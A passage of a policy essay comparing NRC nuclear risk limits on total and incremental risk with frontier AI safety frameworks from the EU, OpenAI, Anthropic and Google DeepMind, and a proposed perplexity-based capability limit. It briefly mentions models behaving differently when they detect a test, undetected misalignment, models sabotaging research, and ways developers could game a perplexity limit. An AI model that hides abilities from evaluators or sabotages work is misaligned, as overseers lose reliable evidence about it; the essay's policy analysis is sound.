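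No operator is likely to make 88 changes that each come so close to the limit. Many changes under 50.59 have no measurable effect on risk, and some reduce it. The proposal would also add a ceiling on total risk, which the existing test does not have. An operator that had used up its margin under 50.59(e) would have to use the old qualitative test or ask for an amendment. Still, a limit on the sum of self-approved increases would restrict careful operators very little, and the surveillance program shows that they can work with one.

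The proposed limit also looks generous because it is five times the 10^-7 used in the NRC's faster review for issues of very little safety significance. The NRC still makes the decision in that review, whereas under 50.59(e) an operator could approve an increase of 4 × 10^-7 by itself. The two routes serve different purposes, since the faster review can lead to an exemption from a requirement and 50.59 cannot. But it is hard to see why the limit should be looser where the NRC does not review the change first.

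The NRC argues that it can reasonably conclude that a very small increase in calculated risk leaves the plant's basic safety case intact, and that the PRA would supplement the deterministic licensing basis, not replace it. This argument is strongest for changes that the model represents well and weaker where the operator's estimate depends on judgment, because NRC staff have sometimes calculated increases several times larger than the operator's for the same problem. Under 50.59(e), nobody would make that second calculation before the change took effect.

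### Changes in methods, and changes that cancel out

The NRC also proposes to let operators change their methods of analysis more freely. At present, an operator needs an amendment to depart from a method in its safety analysis report unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Under the proposal, an operator could adopt a new method without prior approval of that method if the NRC had approved the operator's program for checking models and estimating their uncertainty. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from using better tools.

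A safety margin can shrink in two steps without adding to the calculated cumulative risk. First, a more realistic method may show that a pump has more spare capacity than the old method suggested. A later change to the plant can then use up that capacity. If the PRA treats the pump as working at both steps, ΔCDF is zero each time. The loss appears only in the assessment of safety margins, which has the least detailed guidance of any part of the process.

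Another part of the July 2026 proposal, an optional alternative to the current rule on emergency cooling after a pipe break, would count small changes more strictly. The current rule limits the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal cladding to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Operators sometimes change the computer model behind that calculation or find errors in it. For all but the largest breaks, the NRC would treat these changes and errors as significant once their effects on the calculated temperature, added together regardless of direction, exceed 50 degrees. An error that adds 30 degrees and another that subtracts 25 have a net effect of 5 degrees but would count as 55. The operator would have to report them within 60 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis.

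The same method would be useful for CDF. If a plant's small increases add up to 10^-5 and it then makes one improvement that lowers CDF by 10^-5, the net change is zero. But each estimate could be wrong, so the plant's true risk has become less certain. Adding up the absolute sizes of the changes would prompt the operator to rerun the whole model and check the total.

Under the proposed temperature rule, an operator with minor errors would report them once a year, update its safety analysis report, and measure later errors from the updated figure. A plant that found 40 degrees of errors every year might therefore never reach the 50-degree trigger, although it would still have to stay below 2,200 degrees. The NRC could prevent this by keeping the starting point fixed until the operator completed a new analysis, much as the surveillance program keeps its original test intervals.

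Under the same alternative rule, operators could also make certain plant changes without prior approval if the effects on risk were minimal. They would have to report those changes to the NRC periodically and keep records of the reasons for them.

### The response to the proposal

ACRS supports using risk figures under 50.59. It notes that this raises questions about the PRA's quality, its uncertainty and the effect of later updates, but considers that decades of repeated peer review show that operators can manage these problems.

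The committee's main concern is with the judgments that the risk figures don't cover. The draft guidance is detailed on the PRA and the risk limits but has little on how to decide whether a change maintains defense in depth and safety margins. It mostly tells operators to document and justify their conclusions. In an ordinary risk-informed amendment, NRC staff check these judgments. The committee therefore recommended that early audits and inspections of self-approved changes focus on these judgments, and that the agency adjust its guidance based on the findings.

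This remedy is sensible, but it would catch a bad judgment only after the operator had acted on it. Prior review is most valuable for changes that are hard to reverse, such as removing a backup system. For a change in a test schedule, an audit a year later may be soon enough.

The attorneys general of 11 states, including Illinois, which has more reactors than any other state, asked the NRC to withdraw the whole rule. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), they objected that 45 days was too short a comment period for such a large proposal, and that several provisions would shift oversight from the agency to the companies it regulates. One of these provisions would let operators of repeat reactor designs decide which equipment needs the strictest quality assurance. Their objection that a company has an interest in the outcome of such a decision applies equally to 50.59(e).

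They also cited evidence relevant to self-approval in general. In 2022 the NRC's Inspector General found that three of the four operators it sampled did not track counterfeit or suspect parts in the programs they use to correct problems. The accuracy of a cumulative risk record depends on the operator's information about its own plant. The State Attorneys General asked the NRC to publish requests for alternatives to its standards, its decisions on them, and yearly statistics. A similar public list of self-approved changes, with the ΔCDF of each, would make it much easier to see small increases accumulate.

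The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the think tank that published White's account of the risk limits, was more favorable. It saw many potential benefits in the NRC's recent proposals but urged the agency to check that the rules work together as a system. In a summary of the group's comments on this rule, McGuire wrote that the NRC must keep guardrails in place as it becomes more efficient.

The comment period closed on August 31, 2026. An industry forum post, NukeWorker's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, gave December as the expected date for a final rule. In early December, 50.59(e) still appeared to be a proposal, so operators could not yet rely on it.

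## Applying the same limits to much safer new reactors

Suppose a new reactor design has an estimated CDF of 3 × 10^-7 per reactor-year, less than 1/300 of the total limit of 10^-4. Its operator proposes a change that adds 9 × 10^-7, taking the CDF to 1.2 × 10^-6. The change quadruples the plant's estimated risk, but it is in Region III, so the operator would not normally have to calculate the total. The operator could make 110 such changes before the CDF reached the limit. A single increase of 9 × 10^-6 could also pass the numerical test for CDF, although it would multiply the plant's CDF by 31.

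The total limit does not restrict such a plant in practice. The change limits are fixed amounts, so repeated changes can remove most of its safety advantage. The plant's CDF starts at 3 × 10^-7, about 170 times lower than the average of 5 × 10^-5 that Siu and colleagues reported for existing plants. After ten increases of 9 × 10^-7 each, it is only about five times lower.

These figures are realistic. *White Paper on Options for Risk Metrics for New Reactors* (Dube, 2009), written for the NRC, compared seven new light-water designs with operating plants. The average CDF from equipment faults and similar internal causes was 8 × 10^-6 for operating boiling-water reactors and 2 × 10^-5 for operating pressurized-water reactors. Estimates for the new designs were roughly 10 to 1,000 times lower. One design with passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of pumps,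 had a CDF of around 5 × 10^-8.

### Promised safety or earned flexibility

The case for stricter limits starts with the NRC's public statements. In 1985 the Commission said it expected new designs to handle severe accidents better than earlier ones. When it certified the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor in 1997, it said exemptions should not significantly reduce the design's extra safety. Borchardt (2010), in *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors*, warned the Commission that the existing guidance might not meet these expectations over a plant's life. The NRC also uses the low risk estimates in environmental reviews to consider whether a design needs further protection against severe accidents. If the risk later rises, a decision against an extra safeguard may no longer be justified.

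The case against stricter limits is that a ΔLERF of 4 × 10^-8 has essentially the same effect on public health at an old plant as at a new one, as Dube pointed out. Bradley (2009), representing the Nuclear Energy Institute, argued in *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* that stricter limits would penalize plants for being safer. A company deciding whether to pay for an additional safety system would know that a lower CDF would bring tighter rules. The NRC might also have to grade similar faults differently at a site with both old and new reactors.

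The two sides disagree about who should benefit from the margin below 10^-4. The operator can reasonably use the margin to save money if 10^-4 is safe enough, but the public also has a claim to some of the margin if the NRC approved the design expecting a much safer reactor than that.

Bradley also argued that the new designs' low risk estimates were incomplete because they left out earthquakes, and that the gap with existing plants would shrink as analysts added missing hazards. Part of the margin may therefore not exist, which is a reason not to rush into new limits but equally a reason not to let operators use the margin up.

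### Lower limits, relative limits or no change

Dube discussed lowering the change limits for new reactors, for example by a factor of ten, and replacing them with a percentage of each plant's own base risk. The table shows the largest "very small" increase in CDF under each rule. The 10 percent figure is only an illustration.

| Rule | New plant, CDF 3 × 10^-7 | Existing plant, CDF 5 × 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|
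| Existing limit | 10^-6 (333 percent of base) | 10^-6 (2 percent) |
| Limit ten times lower for new reactors | 10^-7 (33 percent) | 10^-6 (2 percent) |
| 10 percent of base risk | 3 × 10^-8 | 5 × 10^-6 |
| Whichever is stricter, 10^-6 or 10 percent | 3 × 10^-8 | 10^-6 (2 percent) |

A purely relative limit protects the new plant but allows the existing plant a risk increase five times as large as it is allowed now. Applying the stricter of two limits avoids this, and Dube listed that combination as an option. Another version would slope the boundaries on the NRC's charts, so that the permitted increase shrinks as base risk falls.

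Any relative limit needs an agreed base, and Dube expected the industry and the NRC staff to disagree about which base to use. If the base rises after each approved change, successive 10 percent increases compound, and 15 of them quadruple the CDF. The base would also rise if the operator added earthquakes to its model, which would give the plant a larger allowance even though the plant itself had not changed.

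Bradley objected that some of the proposed limits would be too small for risk models to resolve. Many errors cancel when one risk estimate is subtracted from another, but at a plant with a CDF of 3 × 10^-7, a single cause of core damage that the model omits could add more risk than all the causes it includes.

In September 2010, Borchardt gave the Commission three choices: keep the existing guidance, as the industry wanted; revise it to prevent a significant loss of safety, as the NRC staff and ACRS wanted; or lower the numerical limits. The revision would reconsider what counts as a "small" increase and perhaps add tests that did not depend on risk figures. A representative of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought it too early to choose, but said that the public should benefit from safer designs through stricter limits.

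At an NRC meeting in October 2010, the industry's representative conceded that new plants needed additional controls on changes to their design.

### Why the Commission kept the existing limits

In March 2011 the Commission decided to keep the existing limits. The NRC's voting record, *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2011), shows that only one of the five commissioners, George Apostolakis, fully approved the staff's plan, though he wanted more information before it took effect. Chairman Gregory Jaczko supported the plan's aims but wanted a comprehensive assessment first. The other three saw no good reason to change the limits yet.

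Their main argument was precedent. In 1990 the Commission had refused to adopt a stricter CDF goal of 10^-5 for new designs, and in 2008 it had said that advanced reactors did not have to be safer than existing ones. Commissioner William Ostendorff added that companies had applied for licenses on that understanding. The risk estimates were also untested, because no reactor of these designs was yet running in the United States. (The first, an AP1000 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered commercial operation in 2023.)

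Commissioner William Magwood asked why operators would want to make new plants less safe, since many of the new safety features also made the plants more economical. But operators of existing plants regularly ask to relax requirements to save money, and operators of new plants could have the same motive.

The Commission called the existing safety goals and risk guidance "sufficient for new plants" and said new reactors should have more operational flexibility than current ones. It also told the staff to test their concerns in tabletop exercises with the industry and other interested groups, using realistic changes and faults.

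Ostendorff suggested that the Commission might reconsider if operators significantly eroded the margins. He also proposed studying an indicator that would track changes in a plant's CDF as a ratio of its baseline. The indicator could have revealed a gradual loss of safety but would not have limited it.

### What the exercises tested

Borchardt (2012), in *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors*, reported that the licensing exercises had revealed no potentially significant loss of safety. Two commissioners had wanted the staff to define "significant", but Borchardt did not quantify it.

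The staff and industry examined both programs in which operators approve their own decisions. In trial calculations for the AP1000, less frequent testing raised CDF by 10^-9 to 10^-7. For flexible repair times, the staff found combinations of equipment outages that could raise a new plant's CDF tenfold or more if they happened repeatedly. The staff considered this unlikely, partly because the program limits repair times to 30 days and bans operators from voluntarily disabling an entire safety function.

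For a plant with a CDF of 3 × 10^-7, the 30-day limit is often the only one that restricts how long an outage can last. An outage would have to raise the plant's CDF about 400-fold to use up the program's allowance of 10^-5 within 30 days.

The staff also worked through eight actual or hypothetical changes under Regulatory Guide 1.174 itself. They thought operators were very unlikely to propose removing a major safety system, and noted that the staff could reject a change that weakened important backups even if ΔCDF was low. The exercises therefore gave reason to trust the whole review process, including defense in depth, monitoring and the staff's judgment, but did not show that a limit of 10^-6 would by itself preserve the safety of a plant whose total risk is below that limit.

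The exercises did expose one gap. An operator might have been able to remove some equipment for severe accidents, such as igniters that burn off hydrogen before it builds up, without NRC approval. The Commission agreed to close this gap in future design certifications.

A similar dispute arose over equipment that deals with molten fuel after it escapes the reactor vessel. Operators need approval for changes that cause a "substantial increase" in the probability or consequences of such an accident. *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (Fong and Dube, 2011) describes a workshop on whether "substantial" should be defined in absolute or relative terms. One suggestion for consequences combined a relative increase, such as a factor of ten, with the change's contribution to the total chance of containment failure. Under such a test, a large percentage increase in a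 trivial risk need not count as substantial.

### Grading faults at a low-risk plant

Low base risk can also lower the color grade the NRC gives a fault. Dube gave the example of a valve whose failure multiplies a plant's CDF by five and goes unrepaired for 72 days. At a plant with a CDF of 2 × 10^-5, the added chance of core damage is 1.6 × 10^-5, a Yellow finding. At a new plant with a CDF of 5 × 10^-7, the added chance is 4 × 10^-7, a Green finding. The new plant is still much safer, but the NRC could miss an early sign that maintenance there is poor.

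Borchardt proposed adding "deterministic backstops", which would trigger a stronger response to problems such as very long outages or repeated failures, regardless of the calculated risk. ACRS preferred relative risk measures for grading faults and for the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

In October 2012 the Commission rejected the backstops and told the staff to reexamine relative measures for grading faults (NRC memorandum of October 22). The commissioners voted three to two (NRC, *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors*, 2012). Apostolakis, Magwood and the new chairman, Allison Macfarlane, wanted a stronger technical basis for the backstops and a serious study of relative measures. Ostendorff and Kristine Svinicki supported the backstops, and Ostendorff objected that a relative approach would lower the thresholds the Commission had just reaffirmed.

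The limits on proposed changes stayed the same. There is a reasonable case for treating performance monitoring differently from the review of proposed changes, because a relative measure can reveal declining performance early, even when the increase in risk is too small to justify refusing a change.

### From large releases to large early releases

The NRC uses different risk measures when it licenses a new light-water design than when it regulates the finished plant. At the design stage, it applies three goals:

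- CDF below 10^-4 per reactor-year.
- Large release frequency (LRF) below 10^-6 per reactor-year. Unlike LERF, this includes large releases that happen late in an accident.
- Conditional containment failure probability, the chance that the containment fails if the core is damaged, below 0.1.

If every containment failure causes a large release, LRF is CDF multiplied by the conditional containment failure probability. A design that just met the CDF and containment goals would have an LRF of 10^-5, ten times the LRF goal. Dube judged that a containment failure probability far below 0.1 would be hard to achieve in most new designs, so meeting the LRF goal effectively required a CDF below 10^-5, much the same limit that the Commission had declined to adopt directly.

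In 2012 the Commission approved a switch to LERF at or before the first loading of fuel, after which the NRC no longer uses LRF or the containment failure probability to regulate the plant. The main reason was that there was no agreed definition of a large release, and each designer used its own. Existing plants and Regulatory Guide 1.174 already used LERF. The staff had also considered keeping the old measures, with or without LERF, but thought using both would cause confusion and extra work.

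Bradley argued that a LERF of 10^-5 is about as strict as an LRF of 10^-6 if a "large" release means one that could cause an early death. In the NRC's study of five plants, fewer than 9 percent of large early releases met that definition, because weather and evacuation often prevent early deaths. But Bradley noted that designers of new reactors had counted much smaller releases as large. For those designs, the LERF limit is looser, so switching to it from the LRF limit lets operators accept more risk.

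Suppose the containment of the plant with a CDF of 3 × 10^-7 would fail in one core damage accident in ten, always early. Its LERF is then 3 × 10^-8. If a change raises that chance to four in ten, LERF rises by 9 × 10^-8, which is in Region III. With that change, the plant would have missed the old containment goal by a factor of four.

One objective that still applies is for the containment to remain a reliable, leak-tight barrier for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents. After that, the containment should continue to prevent an uncontrolled release. This objective does not become easier to meet as CDF falls, so the change in the example could fail to meet it. Borchardt planned to refer to the objective in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and the NRC added a discussion of new reactors to the guide's 2018 revision.

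Magwood supported the switch but thought LRF was still worth studying, especially after Fukushima, because it can capture how an accident develops over time. The Commission asked the staff to report on the advantages and drawbacks of using LRF at all operating reactors.

### Reactors without a conventional core or containment

Core damage is a useful measure for light-water reactors because overheated solid fuel releases much of its radioactive material. Some other designs dissolve their fuel in molten salt, so they have no solid core to melt. Others seal it in coated particles that can each hold in radioactive material, so damage to a few particles is not a core damage accident. Some designs also rely on several barriers instead of a single pressure-resistant containment building, which makes "containment failure" hard to define.

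The numerical limits do not transfer well either. The calculation linking them to the health objectives used data from a large light-water reactor. A very small reactor holds much less radioactive material, so the same accident frequency would usually mean less risk to the public.

The NRC has worked on licensing rules for all reactor types, known as Part 53. Early staff drafts would have required every applicant to show that its plant met the quantitative health objectives. According to White, the Commission rejected this, and the proposed rule instead had applicants propose a comprehensive risk metric, a measure of the overall risk from running a plant. The metric could be the health objectives themselves, CDF or LERF where they make sense, or a new measure that the applicant justified.

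In August 2026 the NRC published draft guide DG-1443 on how to develop these metrics and the accompanying "risk performance objectives". The notice, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), invited comments until September 21. An overall measure with an objective can test total risk, but the notice does not mention a limit on increases. If the objective is far above a plant's actual risk, it will limit later changes no better than 10^-4 does for the new light-water designs.

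Regulatory Guide 1.261, which the NRC issued in June 2026, endorses an industry method, NEI 22-05, for deciding when an operator needs prior approval for a change. The method is for non-light-water reactors licensed under an approach that relies more heavily on risk analysis than the older rules do. In its Federal Register notice, the NRC explained that the usual 50.59 criteria may not readily apply to such plants. An operator that wants to use the method must request an exemption from 50.59 and propose matching license conditions.

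The new guide is therefore an alternative to the 50.59 screening test and does not replace the two-part test in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Like the proposed 50.59(e), it affects which changes operators can make on their own authority. The underlying licensing approach compares a plant's total risk with the health objectives, but the notice does not say that NEI 22-05 tests both the total and the increase. An operator or drafter who wants both tests would need to confirm that the method's criteria and the plant's license conditions include them.

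## Total and marginal risk criteria now used for AI

AI developers also weigh total risk and increases in risk, but they usually measure an increase from a different starting point. The NRC compares a plant after a change with the same plant before it. In AI policy, the more common comparison is between the world after a model's release and a world with only the models and tools already available. The difference in risk between the two is the model's marginal risk.

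### One release, two increases

Suppose a company replaces its AI model with one that is much better at finding security flaws. The table gives invented figures for the yearly chance of a cyberattack that blacks out a large country.

| What the company measures | Before the release | After the release | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an attack using this company's model | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 percentage points |
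| Chance of such an attack by any means | 2.00% | 2.05% | 0.05 percentage points |

Two different risk figures are correct for this release. The risk from the company's product has grown ninefold by the NRC's measure, but the marginal risk is only 0.05 percentage points, because most attackers who use the new model would otherwise have used a rival's.

A person whom one AI model refuses to help can try another, so strict safeguards at one company may prevent fewer attacks than they seem to. Reactors have no real equivalent of this substitution, because the risk at one plant stays the same if the NRC refuses a change at another. The substitution argument is much weaker for harm that a model causes by itself. One company's model could sabotage that company's research and a rival's model could sabotage the rival's, so the two risks add up.

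Total risk can also be large when each company's marginal risk is small. Suppose five companies offer similar models. The chance of an attack would be 0.1 percent a year without any of the models, and is 2.05 percent with all five. Withdrawing one model would lower the chance by perhaps 0.05 percentage points, because its users would move to the other four. Each company can therefore truthfully report a tiny marginal risk, although the five together have made an attack about 20 times as likely.

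A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI compares some capabilities with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's example of a baseline for one of its thresholds is a world with only the best models of 2023. Similarly, the NRC had the operator at Brunswick measure added risk relative to the original test schedule.

### The European code and Google DeepMind

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its main test applies to a model's total risk. Developers who sign the safety chapter commit to going ahead with a model only if they find its large-scale risks acceptable. Each developer defines its own measurable risk tiers and must leave a safety margin.

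This leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, largely to the developer. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for company safety frameworks based mainly on the code, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

The code also includes a comparison similar to the NRC's. A developer can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already gone through the full assessment. The new model must introduce no new risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant capability tests, and have no other known difference likely to raise the risk. If it qualifies, the developer needs less evidence and can skip some checks, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, much as an operator need not calculate total risk when ΔCDF is very small.

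OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the code and California's law on frontier AI. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, exceeds "acceptable risk levels". Its rules for accepting risk make no allowance for what rivals have released, but they do include a margin for uncertainty. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

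Google DeepMind uses both total and marginal tests in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It defines several danger levels for misuse by the additional harm a model could be expected to enable, which is a marginal measure. Once a model reaches such a level, the company must judge that the overall case for the model's safety is adequate before general release. Google DeepMind has said that its use of these protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

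### OpenAI's allowance for rivals' releases

OpenAI's own standard for severe risks is its *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025). The 2025 version appears to be the latest published, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a replacement was on the way. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. At Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development.

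OpenAI's danger levels are themselves defined partly by marginal risk. A model is rated High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Rivals' later releases do not raise that baseline, so a model can be rated High even if other models already give the same help.

Rivals' releases do matter when OpenAI decides how strong the safeguards must be. Its internal safety group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It sets three conditions:

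- The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The last condition stops OpenAI's safeguards from falling below the weakest developer's, but they could still come close. If a rival blocked half of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocked 99 percent, OpenAI could drop to 51 percent and remain more protective. The first condition would have to prevent this, but OpenAI does not quantify a "meaningful" increase.

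The first condition is also easier to meet when the existing risk is already high. In the cyberattack example, suppose the 0.9 percent reflects weak safeguards. With no rival models available, releasing the model with those safeguards would have raised the chance of an attack by 0.8 percentage points, which OpenAI would surely have called meaningful. After the rivals' releases, the same decision adds only 0.05 points. Under the NRC's rule, by contrast, a plant whose total risk is high may normally add only very small increases.

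One reasonable defense of OpenAI's approach is that OpenAI has no authority over its rivals, whereas the NRC can require a plant to reduce its risk. Refusing to release its own model would do little about attackers who use a rival's. But this approach leaves nobody responsible for the total risk.

### Anthropic's move away from a fixed total

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed to a limit on total risk but did not quantify it. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

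The current version, 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

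Total risk still matters, but mainly as something Anthropic must report. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that analyzes the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little marginal risk.

If the risk from such systems across the industry is high, and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain:

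- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it sees in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

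A high total risk therefore brings more explanation and more senior approval, but no tighter limit. The NRC does something similar when a plant with signs of high total risk proposes a very small increase, but Anthropic's process sets no maximum for the increase. Anthropic also defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Because of the word "unavoidably", the test depends partly on Anthropic's own forecast of its rivals' behavior, and the company has a commercial interest in a pessimistic forecast.

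In some circumstances, Anthropic still makes a commitment close to the old one. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead in building AI that can automate AI research, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay if necessary for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction.

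Anthropic also makes some comparisons with its own earlier models and safeguards. It must publish a new risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If it makes a lasting change to safeguards described in a Risk Report, it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that the change does not significantly increase risk. Anthropic does not define "significantly". The safeguards provision is the closest parallel to the NRC's test of a proposed change, because the model stays the same and the company changes how it operates.

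| Framework | What decides whether a model can go ahead | How comparisons affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer finds total risk acceptable | A model no riskier than an assessed one needs fewer checks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk is within acceptable levels | One biological and chemical tier uses a 2021 baseline |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards sufficiently minimize severe risk | Some danger levels use a fixed baseline, and a rival's release can justify weaker safeguards |
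| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The company finds that benefits justify the risk | Marginal risk can support the decision, with extra disclosure and approval |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | The company finds the case for safety adequate | Added harm defines several danger levels |

### Numerical limits on the probability of harm

None of these frameworks sets a numerical limit on the probability of harm. Their numbers mostly concern severity or capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's Frontier Governance Framework covers much smaller disasters, in which one incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI also says it estimates the probability of harm from several kinds of risk, but its rules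 for accepting risk set no maximum probability.

Anthropic mostly expresses likelihood in words. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not detected is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A severely misaligned model pursues harmful goals its developers did not intend. Readers could reasonably take "very unlikely" to mean anything from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. If mitigation fails 40 percent of the time, the chance of harm is then between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2,500. A regulator could not tell whether that risk was above or below a limit of 1 in 1,000.

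Quantifying such a claim would not by itself make it more reliable. Reactor analysts have decades of data on pumps and valves, yet their estimates of total risk still look low compared with the worldwide accident record. AI developers have far less evidence, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung gave the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They considered such risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

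The NRC similarly uses CDF as a stand-in for health risk, but its staff could show the calculation that connects the two. Nobody has an equally well-supported conversion from an AI test score to a probability of harm. The cybercrime example also limits only increases, so a series of releases could each pass while the overall likelihood kept rising.

Later work has borrowed more directly from nuclear and other high-risk industries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that developers first decide how much risk they will tolerate, then translate that into paired thresholds for capabilities and safeguards, so that when a model reaches a given capability, its safeguards must reach a corresponding level of effectiveness. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts the nuclear industry's method. Assessors trace pathways from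 an AI system's properties to harm in society, and estimate likelihood and severity in bands instead of exact figures. Bands suit the weak evidence, but they are too coarse to detect a change as small as the NRC's "very small" increase, which is 1 percent of its limit on total risk.

### The dispute over a capability limit

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that would not require estimating the probability of harm. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain perplexity.

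On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

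A limit on pre-training perplexity is a limit on total capability, not total risk. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover list four difficulties that Pachocki had already acknowledged. One is that perplexity is not tied to evaluations that developers can act on. A developer cannot tell from a perplexity score alone whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

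Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and noted that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from practice on tasks. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

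Developers might also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. Any text containing a Z would give it an infinite perplexity, so it would never break the limit. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but a company could use a subtler one, such as training a model to give a probability of only about 4 × 10^-44 to one piece of text in every thousand. Its perplexity would rise by about 10 percent, while its other predictions stayed as good as before. Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent auditors to read the training methods and data, and perhaps to retrain a model briefly to reveal hidden abilities. They admit that what counts as gaming may sometimes be unclear, for example if a company changes how it splits text into pieces.

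A developer can also get around the limit without manipulating the score. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, and later stages can add a lot of capability. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. Similarly, if a nuclear plant's risk model leaves out fires, the calculated total can stay under the limit while the actual risk grows.

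The best estimate of how much this matters comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that these models gained capability at a fixed perplexity about 52 percent as fast as the best of them improved overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they would, especially once a limit gave companies a reason to focus on the later stages of training.

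The limit could also lead to a sudden jump when it loosened, because companies could then use all at once the better training methods they had found while waiting. OpenAI's proposal controls when a developer may pass a threshold but, as reported, does not restrict the size of the step that follows.

Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, because slower progress would allow more time and developers could improve an imperfect standard as they found its faults. Kaplan also treats the drawbacks as problems for a complete system to mitigate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far to rely on perplexity, which depends heavily on outside auditors, and OpenAI has not yet proposed any.

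## Drafting a two-part risk criterion for AI

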